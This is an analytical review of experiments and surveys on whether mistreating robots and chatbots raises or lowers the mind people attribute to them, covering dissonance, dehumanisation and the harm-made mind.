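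Participants who had read that Vector could think and feel condemned its mistreatment more (3.98 against 3.57 out of 5), but reading this had no reliable effect on whether they chose a condescending review (*p* = .262). People's views about a robot's mind may affect what they say is wrong more than what they do. But choosing a condescending review is a very mild act, and participants may have picked a review because it was funny. With 67 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

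In an unplanned analysis, participants who had chosen a condescending review condemned mistreatment more than the others did. The odds of having chosen one were about three times as high for each extra point of condemnation. Participants chose the review before they answered the questions about mistreatment, so if they had felt guilty and wanted to excuse themselves, they would probably have condemned it less. Perhaps they didn't think a condescending review counted as mistreating a robot. People who enjoyed teasing Vector may also have been fond of it, as people can be fond of pets they tease.

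This experiment meets two requirements for testing whether harm changes mind attribution, because participants physically mistreated a robot and the researchers randomly assigned them to conditions. But every participant shook Vector, and none rated its mind afterwards. The experiment could have tested the effect of harm if half the participants had stroked Vector instead and all of them had then filled in the questionnaire from the pilot study.

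### Shocks, hammers and crying robots

Earlier experiments used more serious harm. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the learner. Their 20 participants had to give the robot a stronger electric shock after each mistake, while it shook its arms, complained of pain and asked them to stop. All 20 went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% of participants in the version Bartneck and Hu copied, where the learner was a human actor.

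The participants showed compassion for the robot but continued when the experimenter urged them to. This conflict should produce dissonance, though the experimenter's urging also gave them an excuse, as the lack of choice did in the experiment by Davis and Jones. Bartneck and Hu didn't ask these participants about the robot's mind, so it is unknown whether they resolved the conflict by deciding that the robot felt nothing.

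Bartneck and Hu did ask something similar in their next experiment. They had 25 students play with a small crawling robot that followed a flashlight beam. Some of the robots followed it well and others badly. A computer then announced that the robot hadn't become intelligent enough, and the experimenter handed the student a hammer and said it was necessary to kill the robot.

The students rated the robot's intelligence after smashing it, and gave the two kinds of robot reliably different ratings. But no group rated a robot without smashing it, so the ratings can't show whether smashing it changed anyone's view. Intelligence is also closer to agency than to experience, and a guilty student would have more reason to deny that the robot could feel the blows than to deny that it was intelligent. The computer had also just told every student that the robot was unintelligent, which may have affected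 the ratings as much as the smashing did.

More recently, Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University in the Netherlands had people violently shake a robot. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, the robot sometimes did nothing, and at other times made a pitiful crying sound or enlarged its "eyes" to look sad. People felt guiltier when it showed distress. In another experiment, participants chose between shaking the robot and doing a boring task. Most were willing to shake it when it was silent, but they chose the boring task when it cried.

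The dissonance account assumes that people feel guilt, and these experiments show that mistreating a robot can produce some. But people who could do the boring task instead could easily avoid mistreating the robot, so they had little reason to deny its mind. To see whether people do deny it, researchers would have to remove the alternative task or ask people who kept shaking the robot despite its cries.

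Popular Science reports participants' guilt and choice of task, but no ratings of the robot's mind before or after the shaking. It is hard to infer such ratings from the choice, because participants may have avoided the crying either because it seemed to express pain or because the noise was unpleasant. Testing an equally annoying sound that didn't resemble crying would help distinguish these explanations. The experiments also varied how the robot responded rather than whether people harmed it, so they can't show how shaking a robot changes the mind people see in it.

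Other experiments on distress have had mixed results. Keijsers and colleagues cite one in which people were less likely to insist that a robot knock down a tower it had just built when the robot protested emotionally. In another, people hesitated longer to switch off a protesting robot if it had shown no social behaviour beforehand. A plea from a machine that had seemed purely mechanical may be more surprising, and people may hesitate out of confusion rather than pity.

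### Violence toward delivery robots

A December 2025 doctoral dissertation at Temple University applied the distinction between instrumental and moral violence to a food delivery robot in four experiments. Participants were more willing to be aggressive toward the robot if they had something to gain than if they had a moral justification. Describing the robot in more humanlike terms didn't make them less aggressive, and reading that such robots were taking people's jobs made no difference either.

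The stronger effect of gain is consistent with people mostly seeing delivery robots as objects. It makes little sense to punish something that can't understand why you are punishing it, but you might well break into it for the food. The finding about jobs is more surprising, since resentment over lost work is a common explanation for attacks on robots. People may direct that resentment at the company that owns the robot.

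The dissertation also introduced a questionnaire about the humanness people attribute to robots. It covers traits that people think separate humans from animals, such as refinement, and traits they think belong to human nature, such as warmth. These overlap with agency and experience but aren't the same. The dissertation concludes that dehumanisation makes harm seem normal, which is a claim about what leads to violence. The experiments varied the motive and the description of the robot and measured how willing people were to be aggressive, so they don't show how attacking a robot affects the humanness people attribute to it afterwards.

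The table below shows what participants did in each study, whether the researchers randomly assigned them to harm the robot or leave it unharmed, and when the researchers measured how much mind participants attributed to it.

| Study | What participants did | Random assignment to harm or no harm | Measurement of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and Hu, shocks | Shocked a robot | No, everyone gave shocks | None |
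| Bartneck and Hu, hammer | Smashed a robot | No, everyone had the same order | After, intelligence only |
| *Mindless Robots get Bullied* | Answered a virtual robot, often rudely | No, people chose what to say | Order unclear |
| Canterbury punishment experiment | Cut a robot's energy | No, people chose how much | After |
| Keijsers and colleagues, Vector | Scolded and shook a robot, then chose a review | No, everyone had the same instructions | Only in a pilot without harm |
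| Radboud shaking experiments | Shook a robot or did a boring task | No, the robot's response varied | None reported |
| Temple dissertation | Said how willing they were to harm a robot | No, the motive and description varied | Humanness traits, order unclear |

### Why the missing experiment is hard, and easier with chatbots

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, explain why researchers seldom have people abuse robots. Ethics boards may object, and advanced robots are too expensive to destroy. Participants also want to make a good impression, so few will bully a robot spontaneously in a laboratory. If the experimenter orders them to, the experiment may measure obedience instead. Bartneck and Keijsers avoided these problems by showing participants videos, so the participants were only observers.

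Obedience matters less if the question is how harm affects mind attribution. Researchers need to control why participants do the harm. They can then compare people who feel free to refuse with people who don't, as Davis and Jones did. If only those who feel free to refuse deny that the robot has a mind, that would be good evidence for dissonance.

Chatbots reduce several of these difficulties, because insulting one doesn't break anything and people already do it without encouragement. In 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, users were more verbally aggressive and made more sexual comments when it behaved more like a human. This fits the argument that cruelty presupposes a mind, but the researchers used existing conversations, so the cause is unclear. Humanlike replies may have provoked the abuse, or people may have written differently to Cleverbot from the start and got different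 replies.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to insult or mistreat a chatbot, or any other AI system, and then measures how much mind they attribute to it. Unlike a silent robot, a chatbot usually answers an insult, and a hurt or witty answer gives the person new evidence about its mind. Such an experiment would therefore have to give both groups the same scripted replies, or the researchers couldn't tell whether the harm or the replies had changed people's ratings.

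## Experiments that find both effects at once

A robot's average mind score may hardly change if a story about a stabbing makes readers surer that it can feel pain but also lowers their ratings of its other capacities. Wieringa and colleagues reported a pattern like this in both of their experiments on George the robot.

### Pain ratings in the two replications

Wieringa and colleagues wanted to repeat the robot experiment from *The Harm-Made Mind* and test whether its result depended on George's emotional abilities. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan and recruited participants online. After excluding people who rushed through the questionnaire and a few others, they had 429 participants in the first experiment and 677 in the second.

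Each participant read one of four versions of the story, in which George either had emotional abilities or had none, and a man called Dr. Richardson either stabbed or oiled it. For the second experiment, the researchers rewrote the story to make it clearer that Richardson meant to hurt George itself.

Participants rated George's capacity for pain in a single question. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

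| Experiment | Description of George | Oiled | Stabbed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 | +0.34 |
| First | No emotions | 1.84 | 2.09 | +0.25 |
| Second | Emotions | 2.14 | 2.73 | +0.59 |
| Second | No emotions | 1.34 | 1.57 | +0.23 |

The stabbing reliably raised the pain rating in both experiments (*p* = .014 and *p* < .001), mainly because fewer people chose "strongly disagree". The effects were about 0.24 and 0.29 in Cohen's *d*, compared with at least 0.38 in the original paper. The description of George's emotions had a much larger effect, about 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second.

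Participants reacted far more strongly to Richardson than to George. They rated the stabbing about 2.8 points worse than the oiling in the first experiment and 2.4 points worse in the second, and they thought a man who stabbed a robot was much less likely to help or sympathise with other people. If people infer a suffering victim whenever they see a wrongdoer, one might expect such strong condemnation to raise George's pain rating by more than 0.3 or 0.4 points. Most participants seem to have condemned Richardson without concluding that George could feel pain.

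Wieringa and colleagues had predicted that the stabbing would raise the pain rating more when George had emotions. In the second experiment, the average rise was larger with emotions (0.59 points) than without (0.23), but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either experiment (*p* = .67 and *p* = .24). A Bayesian analysis of the second experiment favoured a model without the difference by about four to one, which is only moderate evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the extra rise, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.1 to 0.8 points, so emotions could still make a real difference. The researchers suggest that watching a robot react emotionally might have more effect than reading that it can.

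### The mind score did not rise

Participants also rated George's other capacities, such as fear and planning. The researchers averaged these ratings, but not the pain rating, into a mind score. They used mediation analysis to split the stabbing's effect on that score into a part that ran through the pain rating and a part that didn't. The table gives each part in points on the seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

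| Effect of the stabbing on the mind score | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect, through pain | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25) | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) |
| Direct effect | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.02) | −0.21 (−0.33 to −0.09) |
| Total effect | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.15) | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.15) |

The total effect is close to zero in both experiments. The pooled estimate, from more than 1,100 people, is about −0.03, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.10, so a rise of more than a tenth of a point is unlikely. The original experiment had found a reliable rise in the overall mind people attributed to George. Wieringa and colleagues therefore replicated the effect on perceived pain but not the rise in overall mind, which is the effect the harm-made mind is named for.

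To see how the parts cancel, take the second experiment. The stabbing raised the pain rating by about 0.41 points, and each extra point of pain went with about 0.49 more points of mind. Among people who gave the same pain rating, however, those who had read about the stabbing attributed 0.21 points less mind to George:

$$\underbrace{-0.01}_{\text{total}} \approx \underbrace{-0.21}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.41 \times 0.49}_{\text{indirect, about } 0.20}$$

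Wieringa and colleagues suggest dehumanisation as one explanation for the direct effect. If they are right, and an attack always lowers George's score by 0.21 points through dehumanisation, the total effect depends on how much the attack raises perceived pain. Only the middle row below uses the actual result, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Rise in perceived pain | Path through pain | Path through dehumanisation | Total |
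|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.05 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 0.41 | +0.20 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| 1.00 | +0.49 | −0.21 | +0.28 |

A researcher who reported only the total effect could find that attributed mind falls after an attack that hardly looks painful, rises after a gruesome one, and does not change after one of intermediate severity. The effect of dehumanisation could also vary, since people who profit from an attack have more reason to dehumanise the victim than people who read about it. With about 30 people per group, as in some of the smaller experiments, chance alone would often move the total by a quarter of a point in either direction.

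This could explain many of the contradictory results on harm and mind attribution if harm regularly produced the negative path, but it doesn't always. In Küster and Swiderska's 2020 experiment, the burn raised the mind score through pain and empathy, and its direct effect was about zero.

### A negative path without dehumanisation

Wieringa and colleagues did not measure dehumanisation in these experiments. Their negative path is what remains of the total effect after subtracting the path through pain. When the total effect is zero and the path through pain is positive, the remainder must be negative and equally large, whatever its cause.

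This can happen without anyone thinking less of George. Suppose half of a group are sceptics, who rate George's capacity for pain at 1 and its mind at 2, and half are believers, who rate both at 3. Reading about the stabbing leads everyone to rate its capacity for pain one point higher, perhaps because they think "that must hurt" or want to condemn Richardson. Their opinion of George's other capacities doesn't change.

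| Reader | Pain, oiled | Pain, stabbed | Mind, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Believer | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Within each version of the story, readers who rate pain one point higher also rate mind half a point higher. The stabbing raised the pain rating by one point, so the indirect effect in the mediation analysis is +0.5. The total effect is zero, so the direct effect is −0.5. The negative direct effect means only that a reader of the stabbing version who rates pain at 2 is sceptical that the entity has a mind, while a reader of the harmless version who gives the same rating is halfway to believing it has one.

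The results fit this account about as well as they fit dehumanisation. Harm may have changed how people answered one question about pain without changing the rest of their view of George. The same doubt applies to *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, where harm made people like a robot more through empathy but had a negative residual effect on liking. Empathy and liking tend to go together anyway, so part of that residual could arise in the same way.

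The pain rating and the mind score also overlap in content. Leaving pain out of the score removes the most obvious overlap, but the score still includes fear, hunger and rage. A reader who thinks George can suffer will probably rate some of these higher too, so the figure of 0.49 probably reflects, in part, the same belief measured twice.

Some readers may have lowered their ratings simply because Richardson stabs George's sensors, and a robot with ruined sensors presumably notices less of its surroundings. Wieringa and colleagues raise a different problem with this wording, suggesting that the damaged sensors might have interfered with the description of George's emotions. A version in which Richardson kicks the robot's casing instead would avoid both problems.

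The oiling isn't a neutral comparison either. In the second experiment, participants rated Richardson kinder for oiling a robot with emotions than for oiling one without them (3.40 against 3.06 on a five-point scale), so at least some of them saw the oiling as care. If care raises the mind people attribute to a robot, the oiling could have hidden a rise caused by the stabbing. The researchers think this is unlikely, because Tanibe and colleagues found that bystanders who read about someone repairing a robot didn't attribute more mind to it. They still recommend adding a version in which Richardson does nothing to George.

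### Which capacities changed, and for which robot

Wieringa and colleagues also analysed experience and agency separately, and concluded that harm mainly reduced perceived experience. The direct effects on experience (−0.19 and −0.22) were statistically significant, while those on agency (−0.15 and −0.19) were not. But the estimates for the two dimensions are nearly the same size, and the agency ones just have wider confidence intervals, so the results give little reason to think that harm lowered ratings of feeling more than ratings of planning or self-control.

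For the second experiment, the paper reports an average experience score of 2.39 for the stabbed George with emotions and 3.35 for the oiled one. The apparent drop of almost a full point is probably due to a misprint, because the stabbed group's overall mind score implies an experience score of about 3.2.

In that experiment, the stabbing lowered the overall mind score of the George with emotions from 3.58 to 3.39 and raised that of the George without emotions from 2.00 to 2.17. The two changes differ by about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. These results hint at the pattern Ward, Olsen and Wegner proposed, in which harm leads people to attribute more mind to victims who seem to have little and less to victims who seem to have more.

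However, the first experiment shows hardly any such gap, and nobody had planned to look for one. A score of 3.58 is also lower than the 4.12 that participants in the avatar experiment gave the unburned human face, and a burn increased the mind people attributed to that face. If there is a threshold above which harm lowers the mind people see, it would have to differ between these experiments.

### Three possible reasons for seeing less mind

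If part of the direct effect does reflect people seeing less mind in George, that part still needs an explanation. Wieringa and colleagues first suggest that people dehumanise a robot to justify harming it, as meat eaters deny the minds of animals. But their participants didn't stab George or gain anything from the stabbing, and they judged it to be wrong, so they had no obvious reason to justify it.

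They next suggest that people automatically see a victim and then persuade themselves otherwise. A reader might flinch at the scalpel, remember that George is a machine, and adjust the later answers. Some embarrassment at having felt sorry for a robot could explain this adjustment without any guilt.

They also mention the "uncanny valley of mind", the eerie feeling people can have when a robot seems to recognise and respond to emotions. Denying that the robot has a mind may make it less unsettling. If so, ratings should fall mainly for the George with emotions, as they did in the second experiment. But this alone doesn't explain why stabbing George would make it eerier than oiling it, unless thinking about its pain makes its supposed feelings harder to ignore.

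The suggestion about automatic and reflective responses is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can control how long people have to answer.

### Fast and deliberate answers

Most people believe that robots can't feel anything, so reflection can greatly change their first impression when the victim is a robot. Wieringa and colleagues propose experiments that suppress or encourage reflection. If the stabbing first makes George look like a victim and readers then reason this impression away, the path through pain should be stronger than the negative path when they answer fast, and the negative path should grow when they deliberate.

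Such an experiment would need about 450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a direct effect of −0.21, assuming the same spread of ratings as in the second George experiment. With 150 people in a group, the effect would be only about 1.6 times its standard error, and researchers would miss it more often than not. To establish that speed made a difference, they would also have to show that the paths in the two groups differ reliably from each other. Finding a reliable path in one group and an unreliable path in the other would not be enough.

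It is hard to tell whether the people who read about George answered quickly or deliberately. Wieringa and colleagues say they had ample time to respond, which is true, but the typical participant in the first experiment finished in about four and a half minutes, including more than 35 questions, which left little time for reflection. In the second experiment the typical time was about eight minutes, and the direct effect was almost the same (−0.21 against −0.18). The comparison is crude because the samples and stories also differed, but it gives no sign that people who took longer saw less mind in George.

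Time pressure may also lead participants to misread a question, or to express their anger at the attacker on whichever scale comes first. Researchers can instead limit reflection by giving people a second task that occupies their attention. *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour* used this method to study how people explain what one type of robot does. The confidence intervals were fairly wide, which the researchers took as a sign that people differ a lot.

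Deliberation may also affect people differently if they have a stake in the harm. Someone who has just kicked a robot, or who saves money because a company mistreats one, could use the extra time to find an excuse, whereas someone who only reads about an attack has little to rationalise. Cognitive dissonance would predict that people with a stake dehumanise more when they deliberate than when they are under time pressure.

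### What a dehumanisation score measures

Researchers could also measure dehumanisation directly instead of inferring it from an unexplained remainder, but the questions can be ambiguous. A reader convinced that George can suffer might be especially likely to agree that Richardson treats it as an object, the kind of item Küster and Swiderska used.

This problem would tend to raise dehumanisation scores after an attack, even if readers thought no less of George. Other readers might lower the scores by using the scale to object to the attack and insist that the robot isn't a mere thing.

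Vaes et al. (2026) acknowledge recent criticisms and controversies over the concept of dehumanisation, and hope that an account of the underlying process will help to clarify it. Until then, researchers could at least ask separate questions about how the attacker treats the robot, what the reader thinks the robot can do, and whether its treatment matters.

### Later studies of robot abuse

Wieringa's later work for her doctoral thesis used more realistic harm than the story about George. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, some participants watched videos of robots being mistreated or treated well, while others shook a robot themselves. In one experiment, the longer participants shook the robot, the less of a boring task they had to do. Unlike the readers of George's story, these participants gained something from the harm.

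Radboud University also reports that most participants thought robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence isn't acceptable. Someone can want a robot to cry out for that reason without believing it feels pain. Similarly, a reader could want to see the robot treated as a victim without believing it is one. This is another reason not to assume that every increase in pain ratings means people attribute more mind to the robot.

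In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a robot that looked like a spider, a two-footed machine or a humanoid. They examined how the robot's appearance and the viewers' moral values shaped the viewers' reactions. Like *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), the study concerns which abused robots people respond to. Separating the two paths would also require viewers who see the same robots unharmed.

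It would also help to follow individual people, because the averages for George don't show whether the same readers raise its pain rating and lower the rest, or whether some readers become more sympathetic while others become more dismissive. Wieringa and colleagues propose experiments that compare each person with themselves. Participants could rate George before and after the stabbing, although some would probably stick to their first answers to seem consistent.

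## Which effect to expect toward AI systems

Most people know AI as a program that answers in text and has no face or body to injure. Researchers have done few experiments on harming such programs, so any prediction about them must rely on experiments with animals and robots. The prediction also depends on how much mind people attribute to AI before anyone harms it.

### How much mind people attribute to AI now

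The Sentience Institute, a research group, has asked the US public how much mind they attribute to AI since 2021, in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported the first two waves, with 3,500 respondents. In 2023, one in five American adults thought that some AI system was already sentient (roughly, able to feel). According to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), people attributed a surprising amount of mind to AI in 2021 and significantly more in 2023.

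The latest published wave dates from November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared two samples from it in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. Ipsos and other polling panels recruited the first sample to match the US population. The second came from Prolific, a website where many psychologists find participants.

| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | Ipsos (1,099 people) | Prolific (1,510 people) |
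|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 11% |
| No | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |

So more than half of the Ipsos sample did not rule out that some existing AI can feel. The Prolific sample had more experience with AI (64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample), yet its average mind attribution score was about a tenth lower. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI didn't explain the gap. Psychologists who study AI often recruit on Prolific, so their participants may attribute less mind to AI at the start of an experiment than the general public would.

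These answers are almost two years old, and AI systems have improved a lot since. Pauketat writes that the institute ran another wave in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have published the results.

The AIMS question also groups chatbots with robots. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) separated them by having people rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Every AI system scored above inanimate objects on agency, but the scores were generally low to moderate. Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy, scored highest, though skill at negotiating doesn't indicate a capacity to suffer.

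In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have at least some conscious experience, and that people who used it more often gave it higher ratings. The two-thirds includes everyone who answered above the lowest point on a long scale, so it isn't directly comparable to the 17% in AIMS. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something would be counted in the two-thirds, but would probably answer "no" or "not sure" in AIMS.

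It is also unclear how literally to take these answers. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" from the thought it seems to express, and notes that people with different attitudes can say the same sentence. A user who tells a friend that her chatbot cares about her may believe it, hope it is true, or be playing along.

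### What makes harming an AI seem wrong

Researchers have better documented which AI systems people think it would be worse to harm than how harming a system affects the mind people attribute to it. For *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis ran a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once to compare their importance. They showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings each and asked which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. A pair might include a being with a human-like body that expresses no emotions and a being with no body that expresses many. Each participant saw seven of 11 features, and the researchers randomly set each feature's level.

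The table shows how much more often participants chose a being with the feature than one without it. Most rows compare "to a great extent" with "not at all".

| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +24 |
| Expresses emotions | +22 |
| Recognises emotions in others | +18 |
| Cooperates with humans | +18 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | +16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12 |
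| Acts autonomously | +11 |
| Uses human language | +11 |
| Runs a complex program | +9 |
| Highly intelligent, compared with somewhat intelligent | +8 |
| Robot-like body, compared with no body | +7 |
| Works for a business, compared with companionship | −10 |

Participants always chose one of two beings, so the average being had a 50% chance of selection. The published effects imply that participants chose beings that express no emotion about 39% of the time, those that express some about 49%, and those that express a lot about 61%. The effect is large, but even a participant who thinks it is fine to harm any machine had to pick one from each pair. The experiment therefore shows how the features rank, but not how wrong participants think the harm would be.

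A body helps make people care about an AI but isn't essential. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), the published version of the experiment, identifies human-like bodies and prosociality (a disposition to help others) as the most important features. A chatbot can't have a human-like body, but it can be cooperative and respond to a user's mood.

In the result for moral judgment, a being with a conscience seemed more in need of protection than almost any other. This is hard to reconcile with moral typecasting, which implies that such a being should seem less in need of it. Perhaps people want to protect those who behave well. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) similarly found that when one AI acted immorally, people saw it as less of a moral patient and extended this judgment to AIs as a group.

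### The case for mind denial

If people treated AI systems as meat eaters treat cows, their reasoning would run as follows, though few would put it into words:

1. I benefit from this system.
2. I don't want to stop using it.
3. Using it might harm it, if it has a mind.
4. I never see any harm, so nothing forces me to believe in it.
5. So it probably doesn't have much of a mind.

The first two steps are easy to grant for anyone who relies on an AI system at work. Users also lose nothing by denying that the system can feel, because they can still think it is clever, just as meat eaters can deny that a cow suffers and enjoy the meat no less. In 2025, Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming found that people who attributed more intelligence to a language model took its advice more, while those who attributed more experience to it took its advice somewhat less.

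The fourth step supports the argument less than it seems to. People can easily deny the mind of a victim they don't see, but they can also forget the victim, and people who never think about a harm have no discomfort to relieve. In the 2019 experiment by Tan and colleagues, meat eaters' ratings fell reliably only when they saw a picture of slaughter. The equivalent for AI might be a news report that a popular chatbot suffers. Until something like that appears, most users probably won't deny that chatbots have minds, because nothing has prompted them to consider the question.

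Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025), in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, also use animals as their model and say that economic factors help shape whether people see AI as conscious. But as of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives some people a stake in an AI system and tests whether they then see less mind in it.

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment. The researchers asked people to imagine robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, and showed them a video of one introducing itself. One group learned nothing more. Another read that the robots work in radioactive mines, where the radiation damages and eventually kills them. A third read that the robots' parts wear out with age until the robots die.

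Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that such a robot could understand when it is being harmed, grasp what wear and tear means for its existence, and contemplate its own well-being. They also rated how wrong it would be to harm the robot, exploit it, override its will or let it die. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the scenario, which left 519 participants.

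| What participants read | Capacity to comprehend harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about death | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| Robots die of old age | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| Robots die from work in mines | 40.05 | 35.32 |

Death alone did not change the ratings, so something about the mines lowered them. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the drop to cognitive dissonance about using robots for unsavoury work. Dyadic completion would instead lead us to expect higher ratings, since people had deliberately sent the robots to places where they would die.

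Explanations other than dissonance are possible. The participants had no stake in the mine beyond a general interest in sparing human miners, and the researchers did not measure discomfort. Participants may also have thought of the robots as disposable equipment, much as calling a kangaroo "food" seems to lower ratings of its capacity to suffer. Or they may have wondered why an engineer would give a robot the ability to contemplate its death and then send it into a lethal mine.

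Moral concern also fell much more than attributed mind did. The indirect effect through the capacity to comprehend harm was about 4.2 points compared with the group that read nothing about death, out of a total fall of 15.8:

$$\frac{4.17}{51.14 - 35.32} \approx 0.26$$

So this measure of mind leaves about three-quarters of the drop in concern unexplained. People may be able to accept a robot's exploitation without denying that it has a mind. They can decide that robots matter less, or that a human miner matters more.

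### Can people deny a mind they don't see?

Nearly half of the Ipsos sample said that no sentient AI exists. People who believe this have no more reason to feel guilty about using a chatbot than about using a dishwasher, and without guilt they feel no dissonance. This is the main objection to expecting mind denial toward AI, and it seems right for today's confident sceptics.

It might not hold as AI systems seem more mindlike. Benefit could keep people's ratings from rising instead of pushing them down. Suppose a system shows *s* signs of having a mind, such as remembering past conversations or describing its own states. People who gain nothing from it raise their rating by 0.5 points for each sign, and people who benefit raise it by only 0.3:

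$$M = 1 + (0.5 - 0.2B) \times s$$

Here *M* is the rating on a scale from 1 to 7, and *B* is 1 for people who benefit and 0 for everyone else. With one sign, beneficiaries give a rating of 1.3 and everyone else gives 1.5. With eight, the ratings are 3.4 and 5.0. These invented numbers illustrate why a study of today's chatbots could miss the effect. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3, researchers would need about 660 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the first gap, but only about two dozen in total for the second. In this version, the gap arises because beneficiaries are harder to persuade, and nobody lowers a rating or feels guilty about a particular chatbot.

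Views could still change a lot. Only a quarter of the Ipsos sample thought sentient AI was impossible, and 40% weren't sure. Experts are less hesitant, and the interviewer in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* cites a forecast in which experts put the probability that someone will create digital minds at 73%.

Slow change could have other causes, which weakens this reply. De Freitas and colleagues showed people a photograph of a woman and told some of them that she was an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10 for having consciousness and a soul, she averaged 1.68 when described as a robot and 8.60 when not. In a similar experiment, the belief that the robot wasn't a living organism statistically accounted for much of the difference. If people think that only living things can be conscious, their ratings will stay low however mindlike a machine seems, whether or not they benefit from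 it. Supporting the reply would require evidence that ratings rise more slowly among people who benefit from AI than among people who don't.

So far the evidence on users points the other way. Colombatto and Fleming found that frequent ChatGPT users, who presumably benefited most, attributed more consciousness to it. This correlation doesn't support the reply, though it doesn't refute it either, because people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy using it more.

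Whether people want an AI system to have a mind may depend on how they benefit from it. Someone who uses one to process invoices loses nothing if it has no inner life, and may find that reassuring. Someone who uses one for company may want it to have feelings, because affection from a machine that feels nothing isn't worth much. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Those who heard the argument that robots could were more interested in having one as a companion (3.50 against 1.87 out of 10). The wish to keep a benefit could therefore lead people to attribute more mind to AI companions, although it can only lead them to attribute less to animals they eat.

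A version of the tasting experiment could test this. Researchers could promise half the participants a year's free use of an AI system, show everyone the same evidence that it might suffer, and then ask them to rate its mind. Participants promised free use should give lower ratings than the others if the system processes invoices, but might give higher ratings if it is a companion.

### The case for the harm-made mind

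The opposite prediction also needs several things to be true:

1. People attribute little mind to the AI system beforehand, so their ratings have room to rise.
2. Someone identifiable mistreats it on purpose.
3. It shows distress.
4. So people conclude that it can suffer.

The surveys support the first condition on average, but people can give the same low rating for different reasons. Someone who is unsure whether a chatbot feels anything may well raise their rating after seeing it mistreated, while someone who is certain that only living things can feel may not change theirs at all. The 38% who weren't sure are therefore more likely to show a rise than the 45% who said no. Researchers could ask participants how certain they are before they read about any harm, then compare those who are certain with those who are not.

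Kicking a robot or typing insults at a chatbot involves an obvious human abuser, but many of the things that might harm an AI system, if anything can, do not. An engineer who retrains a model isn't trying to hurt it, and accidental harm doesn't seem to have the same effect on how much mind people attribute to the victim as deliberate harm does.

Emotion was one of the two strongest features in the conjoint experiment, which suggests that visible distress would have a large effect. But its participants were told as a fact that a being expresses emotions. People who see a chatbot write "please stop, this hurts" know that it learned to write from human texts, which contain many such pleas, so they may discount the words. A burned face is harder to discount, although Küster and Swiderska found only a small and uncertain rise for a burned robotic face.

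Even when all the conditions hold, harming an AI system may increase only the pain people perceive in it, as it did for George, a robot with sensors. People would probably not attribute more mind to a harmed chatbot than to a robot like George.

### Four situations

Mind denial and the harm-made mind occur under different conditions, so which effect to expect depends on the kind of AI system, what happens to it and who is judging. The predictions in the table are inferences from existing studies, and nobody has tested them as stated.

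| Situation | Who judges | Visible distress | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone beats a humanoid robot on video | A viewer | If the robot flinches or falls | Small rise in perceived pain |
| A user abuses a chatbot that protests | The user, or someone who reads the chat | In words | Little change for the user, small rise in perceived pain for the reader |
| A firm runs agents that show no distress | Customers and employees | None | No change now, denial if someone raises the issue |
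| An owner deletes a companion | The owner | Only if it protests | Higher ratings beforehand, possibly lower ones afterwards |

### A humanoid robot beaten on video

Harm is most likely to increase the mind people attribute to a robot when they watch a video of someone else attacking it. The viewers have done no harm that they need to excuse, they can see the attacker, and the robot has a body that can visibly be hit. They will probably rate its capacity for pain a few tenths of a point higher on a seven-point scale than if they had seen someone handle it normally. Their ratings of its ability to plan or remember will probably stay about the same.

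The prediction requires only a small extrapolation from stories about George and still pictures of burned faces to a video. The robot's humanoid shape and any attempt to escape should help, since a human-like body and damage avoidance both made harm seem more wrong in the conjoint experiment. But as with George, viewers can condemn the attacker without concluding that the robot feels anything.

In the Ipsos sample, 13% had already seen someone abuse a robot in an animated image or other visual media, and 4% had seen it in person. The first such video may well have more effect than the tenth, but the survey can't show this, because people who watch a lot of robot videos differ in other ways from those who don't.

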